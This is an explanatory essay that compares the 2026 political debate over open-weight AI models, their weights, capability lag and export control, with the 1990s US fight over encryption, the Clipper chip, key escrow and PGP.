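# Political coalitions over open-weight AI models and the lessons of the 1990s encryption fight

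## Encryption, model weights and why governments try to control them

Open-weight AI models are systems that anyone can download, run and alter, because their developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. In 2026 American politicians were debating whether to limit such releases. Companies, campaigners and politicians with little else in common opposed limits, and an equally mixed group supported them.

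In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, whose keys are too long for anyone, including a government, to find by trying them all. A coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union, Phyllis Schlafly's conservative Eagle Forum and Microsoft fought the restrictions, and most were gone by the end of 1999. Whether that history is a useful guide to AI depends partly on how similar the two technologies are.

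### Encryption and keys

Encryption combines a message with a secret value, the key, to make it unreadable. Cryptographers call the readable message plaintext and the scrambled one ciphertext, and only someone with the right key can turn ciphertext back into plaintext. These definitions follow *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history of the 1990s encryption dispute from New America's Open Technology Institute. The institute favours strong encryption and writes from the perspective of the side that won, a bias that affects the history's judgments more than its dates.

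A computer stores a key as a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion keys per second could try them all in about a second. The same machine would need about 20 hours for a 56-bit key and about ten billion billion years for a 128-bit key. Longer keys add very little work for the user but increase the eavesdropper's work exponentially. Much of the 1990s dispute was therefore about how many bits a product's keys could have.

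Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to agree on a secret key, either by meeting or by trusting a courier. This was practical for armies and embassies but mostly not for strangers. For much of the twentieth century, governments, militaries and intelligence services were almost the only users of sophisticated encryption.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which ended this monopoly. Each person makes a linked pair of keys. The public key can only scramble messages, so its owner can publish it. Unscrambling them requires the private key, which the owner keeps secret. Two people who have never met can then write to each other in confidence.

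A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, all then at MIT, turned the idea into a working system called RSA, after their initials. It relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy but recovering them from their product is hard. A toy version uses the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. The public key is the pair (3, 33) and the private key is the pair (7, 33). To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the third power, which gives 64, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

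In 1991 the computer scientist Philip Zimmermann, working outside government, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), one of the first practical programs that let ordinary people encrypt their email and files. Kehl and colleagues write that from the 1970s onward, American intelligence and military officials regarded civilian cryptography as a threat and tried to discourage or halt research on it. The National Security Agency depended on intercepting messages it could read, and the police wanted to keep their wiretaps. To preserve this access, the government proposed the Clipper chip in 1993, a telephone encryption chip to which it would hold spare keys.

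### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model is a program that does arithmetic on text. Its quality depends mostly on the numbers it uses, called weights or parameters. Training starts with more or less arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them until the model's output improves. This takes enormous quantities of chips and electricity, and the result is a file containing the weights.

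Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or a little over half a byte per weight, and fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Developers differ in how much they publish. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary that argues for open models, describes a range from closed to fully open-source. Users of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, send queries to the model, but the weights stay on the company's machines, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. Developers of fully open-source models publish the weights, the training code and information about the training data, so that an outsider could in principle rebuild the model. Many releases fall in between: the developer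 publishes the weights but not the training code or the information about the data. "Open-weight" covers any model with downloadable weights, whether or not the developer publishes the rest.

Fully open models are rare. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Moonshot does not claim that K3 is fully open; its own materials say "open weight", as Willison points out. Its licence requires any business that sells access to the model as a service, and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

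To run an open-weight model, a person needs the weights, software to do the arithmetic (freely available) and chips with enough memory. The chips are the obstacle for K3, which is so large that it needs at least one server full of data-centre processors. Most people will rent access instead. On the day the weights came out, seven providers were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most charged the same price as Moonshot, which was $3 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $15 per million output tokens.

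Smaller models need far less hardware but are less capable. Mozilla put the best model that runs on one server ten points below the top score on a widely used index of AI ability, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor 23 points below. In August 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the most advanced AI within a year, a result listed in its *Open-weight models*.

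### Why both are hard to control

An encryption program and a file of weights are both information that can take years to create but costs almost nothing to copy. A government can seize a shipment of rifles because the rifles are in one place, but no authority could have rounded up every copy of PGP once Zimmermann had released it, and the same is true of K3.

Other developers can also modify an open-weight model and publish their own versions. The chip company Nvidia published a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Nvidia's version runs faster, possibly with some loss of precision, and would still be available if Z.ai withdrew the original.

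Governments still have reasons to try. They feared that encryption would stop them from reading the messages they intercepted, and they now fear what strangers may do with a capable open-weight model when no developer can stop them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the two governments' testing bodies, tested K3 on hacking tasks for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests, did not keep it from attempting attacks. The developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards for every user at once, but Moonshot cannot do that to copies of K3 on other people's machines.

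National rivalry is another reason governments try to control model weights. The Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* reports that after K3 appeared, the White House and Congress weighed proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models while American companies scrambled to catch up.

### Export control, deemed export and distillation

Governments mostly try to control encryption software and model weights before they leave the country, because nobody can recall a copy afterwards. Their main tool is export control, which requires a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or persons. Until 1996 the United States classed cryptographic tools as munitions and limited the key length in products that companies could sell abroad. Many firms sold foreign customers weaker versions of their products or stayed out of foreign markets.

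A deemed export takes place inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an engineer on its staff who is a foreign citizen without US permanent residence, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, and the company may need a licence.

A model's abilities can also leak through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used answers from its large R1 model to train much smaller models, which gained some of R1's reasoning ability. A developer can do the same with a rival's closed model by sending it questions and saving the replies, even if the rival's weights are perfectly secure. It is unclear how much K3 relied on distillation. Zvi Mowshowitz called it "somewhat distilled" in *On Kimi K3*, but this is a commentator's judgement, not a measurement. The Decoder,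 a technology news site, suggested distillation as a reason for K3's weak results on hacking tests.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. The count covers only one marketplace, but the Chinese developers on it, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, are also prominent elsewhere. Other open-weight developers include Mistral in France and, in the United States, Amazon and start-ups such as Reflection and Poolside.

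K3 did the most to bring them to Washington's attention. When it launched on 16 July 2026, it was the largest open-weight model available, much larger than DeepSeek V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (Fortune, 2026). It beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, which means building web pages and interfaces. Until then, American officials had been reassured by estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

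The headline was too strong, though the gap is now short. The most recent estimate, dated 3 December 2026, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. For each open-weight model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more training, scored 337. A closed model had reached that score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

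Such figures depend on the date they are measured. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day every day since. Averages are steadier, and Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

Open models may lag by more than four months, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, towards tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

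Figures that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo fit the pattern. On DeepSWE, a common coding benchmark, K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On software tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training, K3.1 Pro scored 58.6 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Amazon competes with Moonshot and is a large investor in Anthropic, so readers should be cautious about its private test, but the reversal is large. All these comparisons leave out the models that closed developers have built but not released.

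The lag is also longer in cyberattack skills, one of the abilities that worry governments most. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated it at six to seven months in October. The best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of those scores are based on only a few tests. In July, UK AISI had used its own methods to estimate a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in earlier measurements.

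K3 fell well short of the leading models in the joint British and American assessment. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest models did so in about 20 cases. In a simulated break-in to a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

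Open-weight models trail closed models by three to four months on broad measures and about six months on cyber capabilities, though the true figures may be higher. A government therefore has roughly that long between seeing what a released closed model can do and finding a similar one free to download.

### Timeline

Encryption:

- 1976: Diffie and Hellman publish public-key cryptography.
- 1977: Rivest, Shamir and Adleman develop RSA.
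- January 1991: Senator Joe Biden adds language to a draft anti-terrorism bill urging that communications providers let the government obtain plaintext when the law authorises it. The proposal does not advance.
- 1991: Zimmermann releases PGP.
- 16 April 1993: The White House announces the Clipper chip.
- February 1994: The government adopts the chip's technology as a federal standard.
- June 1994: The computer scientist Matt Blaze reveals a serious flaw in it.
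- 1996: An executive order moves most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list.
- September 1999: The White House announces the end of virtually all limits on exporting retail encryption products.

Open-weight models:

- July 2024: Meta releases the weights of Llama 3.1 405B.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1.
- July 2025: Moonshot releases Kimi K2.
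- 16 July 2026: Moonshot launches Kimi K3.
- 23 July 2026: UK AISI and CAISI publish their assessment of K3's cyber capabilities.
- 27 July 2026: Moonshot publishes K3's weights.
- July 2026: Technology companies defend open weights in a public letter.
- Summer 2026: Washington debates a ban on open weights and declines it.
- 4 November 2026: Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- 1 December 2026: Amazon releases Ergo.

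## How key escrow worked, from the Clipper chip to key recovery

In key escrow, a third party stores a copy of each decryption key for release to the authorities. The US government's first public version, the Clipper chip, began with a telephone accessory.

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that sat between a telephone and its handset and scrambled calls to anyone who owned another one. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the federal government's own cipher, whose 56-bit keys were long enough at the time to defeat a wiretap. Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, writes in his memoir *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials feared criminals would buy the boxes. The NSA hurriedly drew up plans for a chip that would let wiretappers decrypt calls. The government persuaded AT&T to use the chip by promising to buy many of the boxes, and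 AT&T recalled the DES models.

The police had encountered little encryption until then because the equipment was expensive and awkward to use, but a cheap device from a famous company threatened to change that. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history based partly on interviews with participants, quotes a classified FBI report from 1992. The bureau warned that unregulated strong cryptography would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". It wanted encryption that a user's adversaries could not break but the police could decrypt in real time, and it wanted to ban any product that did not meet both requirements. The NSA also worried that exported encryption would hide foreign messages from it.

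The White House thought it had found a middle way. *Public Encryption Management* (1993), the White House papers that launched Clipper, declined to ban encryption but also denied that every American had a right to an unbreakable commercial product. Under the plan, buying the chip would be voluntary, buyers would get stronger encryption than most products offered, and the police would gain no new legal power to listen in. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that Vice President Al Gore considered key escrow an elegant answer and every other option an unsatisfying compromise.

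### The chip and its keys

Clipper scrambled calls with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Skipjack's 80-bit keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, so an eavesdropper would have had about 17 million times as many keys to try. To reassure buyers, the government let a small panel of outside cryptographers inspect the cipher. They found no significant risk that a shortcut could break it, and estimated that it would take 36 years for the cost of trying every Skipjack key to fall to what trying every DES key cost in 1993.

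The secrecy protected the NSA's methods, but it also kept people from building phones that used Skipjack without the escrow. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for federal agencies, gave this second reason in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). Skipjack therefore came only in chips that were hard to take apart. Even so, this protection was short-lived for a national standard. NIST cited estimates that a specialised laboratory with $1 million to $4 million to spend would need one to four years to defeat the design.

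Each chip contained a 32-bit serial number, an 80-bit unit key that no other chip had, and an 80-bit family key that all the chips shared. The government kept a copy of each unit key in two parts. NIST held one, and an office of the Treasury Department held the other.

The designers split the 80-bit key into two components using exclusive-or, an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. Suppose the key is 1011. The computer picks a random first component, say 0110. The exclusive-or of the key and this component is 1101, which becomes the second component. Combining 0110 and 1101 in the same way gives back 1011. Either component alone is a random string and gives its holder no information about the key. If each agency had instead held half of the key, a dishonest official could have found the other 40 bits by trying about a trillion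 values.

When two people began a secure call, their phones agreed on a new session key, which encrypted that call and no other. Each chip then sent a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, which it built in two layers:

- It encrypted the 80-bit session key with its own unit key.
- It added its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors or tampering, and encrypted the whole package with the family key.

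The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid access field. This rule was meant to stop people from using Skipjack while withholding the field from the police.

### From court order to plaintext

The fullest account of the procedure comes from Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, which describes the system as it stood in June 1994. Neither was a neutral observer. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had sat on the Skipjack panel and defended the scheme in public, and Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST. To listen to an encrypted call, the police would go through these steps:

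1. They obtain a court order for the wiretap, and the telephone company routes the suspect's line to a monitoring site.
2. They run the scrambled call through a decrypt processor, a PC with a special circuit board and the family key. It opens the outer layer of the access field and displays the chip's serial number.
3. They send both escrow agencies a certificate with the serial number, the legal authority for the wiretap and its duration. A government attorney confirms that the wiretap is lawful.
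4. At each agency two officers open a double-locked safe, copy the component for that serial number onto a disk and carry it to the monitoring site.
5. The processor combines the two components into the unit key, decrypts the session key with it, and then decrypts the call. It can do the same for calls that the police recorded while they waited.
6. When the authorisation expires, the police erase the unit key and send both agencies confirmation.

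These precautions were serious, though nobody had yet released a key for a real case. Because they were also slow, officials planned to replace the couriers with electronic transmission, so that police could decrypt a call within two hours of presenting the certificates.

In *It Came From Planet Clipper*, law professor Froomkin (1996) pointed out that anyone holding a chip's released unit key could decrypt both sides of every later call on that chip. Only the order to erase the key prevented this. One industry group had warned NIST that the key would decrypt past calls too, and NIST replied that future chips might include a technical limit. Agencies had issued the rules for releasing keys as internal procedures with no statute behind them, and Froomkin noted that the government could rewrite them at any time, perhaps without telling the public.

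### Blaze's forged access field

The scheme worked only if callers sent a genuine access field, and anyone hiding from the police had a reason not to. In 1994 Blaze investigated what would stop them from leaving it out or faking it. The NSA had given him prototype cards that used the same escrow system for email and computer files, and had agreed to let him publish his findings.

Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, found that almost nothing stopped a sender from using a fake access field. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not decrypt the session key in the field to confirm that it was the right one. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which a random 128-bit string would pass about once in 65,536 (2<sup>16</sup>) tries. The sender did not need to know the family key or how the checksum worked, because he could test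 each string on his own card.

Blaze's card took about 38 milliseconds per test, so the average search would take

65,536 × 38 milliseconds = 2,490,368 milliseconds, or about 41.5 minutes.

Blaze rounds this to 42 minutes, though an earlier draft gave 28. Because each try is independent of the last, half of all searches would finish within 29 minutes, but about one in four would take more than an hour. The work can be split among machines, so 60 cards would find a forgery in about 42 seconds on average. Police who decrypted the forged field would get a random serial number and a useless key, and a recipient with an ordinary card would notice nothing.

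Blaze acknowledged the attack's limits. It did not break Skipjack or expose anyone's messages. It was too slow for telephone calls, Clipper's main purpose, and AT&T's box had no external connection for testing forgeries. The attack was better suited to email and stored files, where delay matters less, and Blaze built a working file-encryption program that ran the search in the background.

The government's reply was reasonable but incomplete. In NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued on 2 June 1994, officials said they had always known that a determined user could defeat the access feature, but that such a person would more likely buy a product without escrow or encrypt the message a second time with another device. Denning and Smid added that the production cards would pause or lock after too many invalid fields. Blaze proposed a 32-bit checksum, which would have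 raised the average search on one card from 42 minutes to about five years. To make room for it, the chip could leave 16 bits of the session key out of the access field, and the police could recover them by trial in a few seconds.

Blaze's paper was less decisive than Kehl and colleagues suggest when they call it the "final death blow" to Clipper. The flaw barely affected telephones, and the NSA could have fixed it. Blaze wrote in 2011 that his paper may have hastened Clipper's end but that escrow would probably have failed anyway. A growing store of keys would have attracted thieves, and Clipper required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. His finding did more harm to the government's credibility, because the government had asked the public to trust a secret design and an outsider had found a flaw in it without seeing any of the classified parts.

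### Few people wanted the chip

Buyers had shown little interest in Clipper even before Blaze's paper. NIST had invited public comments in July 1993 and received 320, from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the comments from industry and individuals were hostile, and Kehl and colleagues counted only two favourable comments overall. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposed the chip, had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments, so they were not a fair sample of public opinion. But computer companies and trade associations had also objected, and the government needed them to build the products.

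Two of the objections mattered most later. Five industry organisations and 200 individuals asked for a guarantee that Clipper was not a first step towards banning other encryption, and the FBI's 1992 recommendations gave them good reason to ask. NIST answered that the standard was voluntary and that the administration had promised not to propose such a law. One organisation and 20 individuals said that criminals were unlikely to use the chip. NIST replied that the administration hoped to make escrowed devices widespread and affordable, so its answer depended entirely on the devices selling well.

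The government adopted the standard in February 1994, but products using it sold poorly. To seed the market, the FBI bought about 9,000 of AT&T's boxes at over $1,000 each, for a total of more than $9 million. No other company brought a full product to market. The government was the only major customer, and most of its boxes sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the text accompanying a photograph of the device. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* gives the price of a programmed chip alone as $26, whereas another copy of an encryption program cost almost nothing.

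The escrow system was also expensive. NIST expected to spend $14 million setting it up and $16 million a year running it. Spread over 9,000 boxes, the running cost would have been nearly $1,800 per box per year.

### The retreat to private key holders

After Clipper, the government gave up the secret cipher and the special chip but still wanted spare keys to be held in escrow. Under its next proposal, often called commercial key escrow, companies could build escrow into their own software, using a cipher of their choice and keys of up to 64 bits. Government-certified private firms would hold the spare keys. In return, companies could export the products more easily, which was attractive because the government usually refused export licences for keys longer than 40 bits.

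The administration announced another version on 12 July 1996, in which "trusted private sector parties" would hold the keys. Officials now preferred the term "key recovery", which described one real use of the system. People and companies could recover their own keys, such as when an employee left with the only key to a business's files. Jarvis and Martin also see some value in the change of key holder. A federal agent who wanted to misuse the system would now have had to get past a private company, though the company might give in to legal or commercial pressure.

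In October 1996 Gore offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys after a single government review if they committed to building and marketing products with key recovery. Each licence lasted six months, and a company that could not show progress might lose it. After two years, companies could export products with keys longer than 40 bits only if those products had key recovery.

The offer was useful to companies but not generous. They would get a temporary licence for encryption of modest strength, and in exchange they would have to redesign their products permanently. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find by trying every possible key as a 40-bit key does, but a fast enough machine could still find one within a day.

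Eleven companies, including Apple, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and the cryptography firm RSA, formed the Key Recovery Alliance that month, and it grew to more than fifty. A spokeswoman for Gore said that the government had a "critical mass" of willing companies. This was probably optimistic. Apple, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and RSA had all belonged to a coalition that wrote to President Clinton in 1993 with concerns about Clipper. Jim Bidzos, RSA's chief executive, described key recovery as a way to take advantage of what governments would allow in an imperfect world. The Alliance's size is good evidence that companies wanted export licences, but not that they or their customers wanted key recovery.

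### The 1997 risks report

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group with industry funding, brought together nearly a dozen cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest. In May 1997 they published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. Jim Dempsey, who worked for the center, told Jarvis and Martin that the experts asked whether the system would work and put aside both civil liberties and the contest between freedom and security.

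They concluded, in a passage that Kehl and colleagues quote, that adding key recovery makes an encryption system "inherently less secure", more expensive and harder to use. The weakness is inherent because every key recovery system must by definition give someone other than the users a way to the plaintext, whereas a longer checksum could repair the flaw that Blaze found in the Clipper cards in 1994.

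That extra way in is the first source of risk. Two people who encrypt a call can discard the session key when they hang up, and a thief who later steals everything they own still cannot decrypt a recording of the call. Key recovery removes this protection, because someone must keep the means to decrypt the call for as long as the police might want to. Thieves, corrupt employees and foreign spies can all try to obtain those means. Diffie had made a related point about Clipper in 1993, when he argued that escrow again required people to trust a third party with their keys, which public-key cryptography had made unnecessary.

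The second problem is scale. Clipper had one cipher, one firm that programmed the chips and two escrow agencies, yet even this system needed safes, couriers and officers working in pairs. The facility could program about 120 chips an hour, so a million chips would have taken almost a year of work day and night. Key recovery was supposed to cover many companies' products and involve many key holders, in several countries with different laws. The experts thought that a secure system of this size would be extremely complicated, and that nobody in the field yet had the experience or skill to build one.

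The third is cost, which would fall on everyone who used encryption, although the police would never want to read most of their messages.

In 1997 the experts made an engineering judgement about a system of a certain size. They did not prove that safe key recovery is impossible, and they allowed that someone might build it, though the risks and costs might still be unacceptable. But nobody had demonstrated a system that met the government's requirements, so the burden of proof was on the officials who wanted everyone to use one. Dempsey recalled that after the report the government could no longer simply ask the public to trust its expertise.

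### What escrow's defenders could answer

Denning and Smid had answered the security objection three years earlier. They argued that wiretaps were essential against organised crime and terrorism, and that split keys, paired officers and audits made the risk of unauthorised access negligible. Banks and armies had used similar methods for years. But they acknowledged that they had not assessed how well the safeguards worked, so their claim of negligible risk was only an assertion. They were also describing the safeguards of the small, slow system, before the planned move to electronic transmission.

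Escrow's defenders had a better reply to the complaint that criminals would use other encryption. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that the NSA expected criminals, terrorists and Philip Zimmermann, the creator of PGP, to write their own. The agency was not very worried, because it expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. Baker said it would have settled for keeping every company with more than $10 million in annual revenue from writing encryption software. Denning likewise recalled that PGP was far too hard for the average person to use.

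On this view, escrow could be useful without catching the most careful criminals, as long as it was built into the encryption that came with ordinary phones and software. Most people, criminals included, would use that encryption without thinking about it. This argument is sensible, and the existence of PGP does not refute it. But a voluntary product becomes the default only if manufacturers and buyers want it, and they did not want Clipper. If escrow had become the default, the 1997 experts' worry would also have been more serious, because the key holders would have had access to almost everyone's messages.

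Baker also thought companies had given up too easily on foreign customers, who were expected to refuse any product whose keys Americans held. A company could have left the keys for products sold in Turkey with a holder in Turkey who answered to Turkish courts. Nobody examined the idea closely, he said, because "Nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies". He may be right that some buyers would have accepted it. The proposal addresses distrust of Washington but makes the security problem worse, because each new country adds another store of keys to protect.

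The government had given up on escrow by the end of the decade, and the NSA published Skipjack in 1998. Blaze later used the official wiretap counts to test the FBI's earlier fears about encryption. In 2010, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases, and it never kept them from the evidence they wanted. According to Blaze, this was because they could usually get the plaintext or the keys from a computer at one end of the conversation. The figures suggest that encryption did little to hinder ordinary policing, but they omit wiretaps that police never sought because they expected encryption, and they do not cover the NSA's foreign intelligence work.

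## How encryption export controls worked and where they failed

Americans could legally use any encryption at home, so key escrow depended on persuasion. The government's real legal power was over exports, which officials could block by refusing a licence.

The State Department licensed exports of munitions, and the Commerce Department licensed dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. Until the end of 1996, the State Department had jurisdiction over most encryption exports. Its munitions list, which Judge Charles Richey quoted in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), covered any cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", so a program for encrypting email came under the same law as tanks and radar.

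*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes the munitions rules as much harsher than the rules for dual-use goods. Diffie and Landau both worked at Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser rules. Each munitions licence named a product and a customer. Approval could take weeks or months, and a manufacturer that sold through resellers often did not know who the final customer would be. When officials licensed dual-use goods, they considered whether foreigners could buy the same thing elsewhere, but the munitions law had no such test.

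Officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption by strength. This works badly because a bank moving a billion dollars needs a cipher as strong as the military's. In 1992 the National Security Agency, the Commerce Department and the software firm RSA Data Security nevertheless agreed that products using one of two approved RSA ciphers, with keys of no more than 40 bits, would get quick export approval.

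### How an export rule shaped products at home

A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed a product it could export. It could have sold a stronger version at home, but engineers have to design security into a product from the start, and the two versions would have had to work with each other. Foreign customers would also have known they were getting second best. Diffie and Landau think companies would have accepted these drawbacks if American buyers had demanded good security, but few did.

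Apple, Microsoft and Lotus were big enough to make separate foreign versions, with weak encryption or none. Jarvis and Martin point out that many other firms made only the weak version and sold it everywhere. American customers could therefore end up with 40-bit products because of a rule about exports.

Officials wanted this effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) reports that the Clinton administration relied on export controls to influence what Americans could buy, partly because it doubted it could get limits on domestic use of encryption.

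### What 40, 56 and 128 bits meant in practice

Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could find a 40-bit key in about a month. If a month was enough to try every possible key, the computer tried about 420,000 keys per second. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours, using a purpose-built machine that had cost less than $250,000. The machine tried about 90 billion keys per second and found the key after searching roughly a quarter of the possibilities.

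The time needed to try every key is the number of keys divided by the search speed:

| Key length | Number of keys | Personal computer, 1992 | EFF machine, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1 month | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 5,400 years | 9.3 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> years | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> years |

On average, a search finds the key after trying half the possibilities, so the EFF machine would have needed four to five days for a typical 56-bit key. In a second contest in January 1999, the machine and nearly 100,000 PCs together found the key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, a time the Congressional Research Service mistakenly gives for the 1998 search.

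A limit on key length therefore allows less protection as computers improve. Keys at the 40-bit limit gave a business some protection against a nosy competitor in 1992 but almost none by 1998, while faster computers made no practical difference to the security of 128-bit keys.

The NSA could surely break 40-bit encryption, but Diffie and Landau explain that it still objected to exports of 40-bit products because of the volume of encrypted messages they would produce. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. When few people encrypt, encryption itself marks a message as interesting. If even a few percent of the world's messages had been encrypted, however weakly, the equipment could no longer have selected which ones to keep, and the NSA's disks would have filled up. The 40-bit compromise therefore probably pleased neither side, since companies got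 keys too short to protect a product plan and the NSA still faced the prospect of being unable to sort its intercepts.

### PGP and the internet

The controls worked best on companies, which had sales to lose. Philip Zimmermann gave away PGP, an encryption program that used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. People posted it only on American sites, but copies soon spread around the world.

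US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, and a federal grand jury in San Jose took up the case. The legal question was whether putting a program on an American server that foreigners can reach counts as exporting it. A government victory would have restricted publication inside the United States too, since an author had no easy way to limit downloads to Americans. Jarvis and Martin note that Customs acted two months before the White House announced the Clipper chip, and they suggest from this timing alone that someone may have wanted PGP out of the way. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

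The government then settled the question by regulation. From December 1996, the Commerce Department defined exports to include posting encryption software on an internet site open to foreigners, unless the publisher took precautions to keep them out. The department also denied encryption the publication exclusion, which generally exempts information and software already made public from US export controls. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) lists this among several ways the rules treated encryption more strictly than other software. The new definition gave American authors a reason to be careful, but it could not affect the copies of PGP already abroad.

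### Source code in books

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler then translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Because source code is text, a publisher can print it.

MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, so a buyer abroad could scan the pages and compile a working copy. The government did not try to stop the book. Diffie and Landau guess, plausibly, that this is why the Zimmermann investigation ended, since a prosecutor would have had to argue that text which was legal in print became criminal when stored on a disk.

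The 1996 rules kept the exemption for print, though the government reserved the right to control source code printed for easy scanning. Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company in 1997, tested the exemption with a commercial product. In March 1998 it announced that a Swiss company had developed a 128-bit version of PGP from a book by Zimmermann, and a Dutch firm sold this version under the PGP name. Network Associates believed that nobody had broken the law because it had given the Swiss company no technical help. The export ban delayed and inconvenienced Network Associates somewhat but did not keep the product from European buyers.

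### Foreign products

Foreign programmers could also write their own encryption. In 1997 a survey by the firm Trusted Information Systems found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. A George Washington University study in June 1999 found more than 800 foreign products from 35 countries.

These figures show that a foreign bank or criminal gang that went looking for strong encryption could find it. Opponents of the controls cited them as proof that the policy was pointless, but they provide little evidence of what ordinary foreign buyers, who took whatever came with their software, were using. The counts give a little-known program the same weight as one on millions of computers. In the 1999 study, researchers could confirm strong encryption in at least 167 of the foreign products, or about a fifth. Supporters of the controls conceded that strong foreign products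 existed, but said that few people used them and that some were weaker than advertised.

### Karn and the floppy disk

Three Americans challenged the rules in court. One of them, an engineer named Phil Karn, asked the State Department in February 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several ciphers. Within three weeks, officials said the book was outside their jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same source code, and they classified it as a munition.

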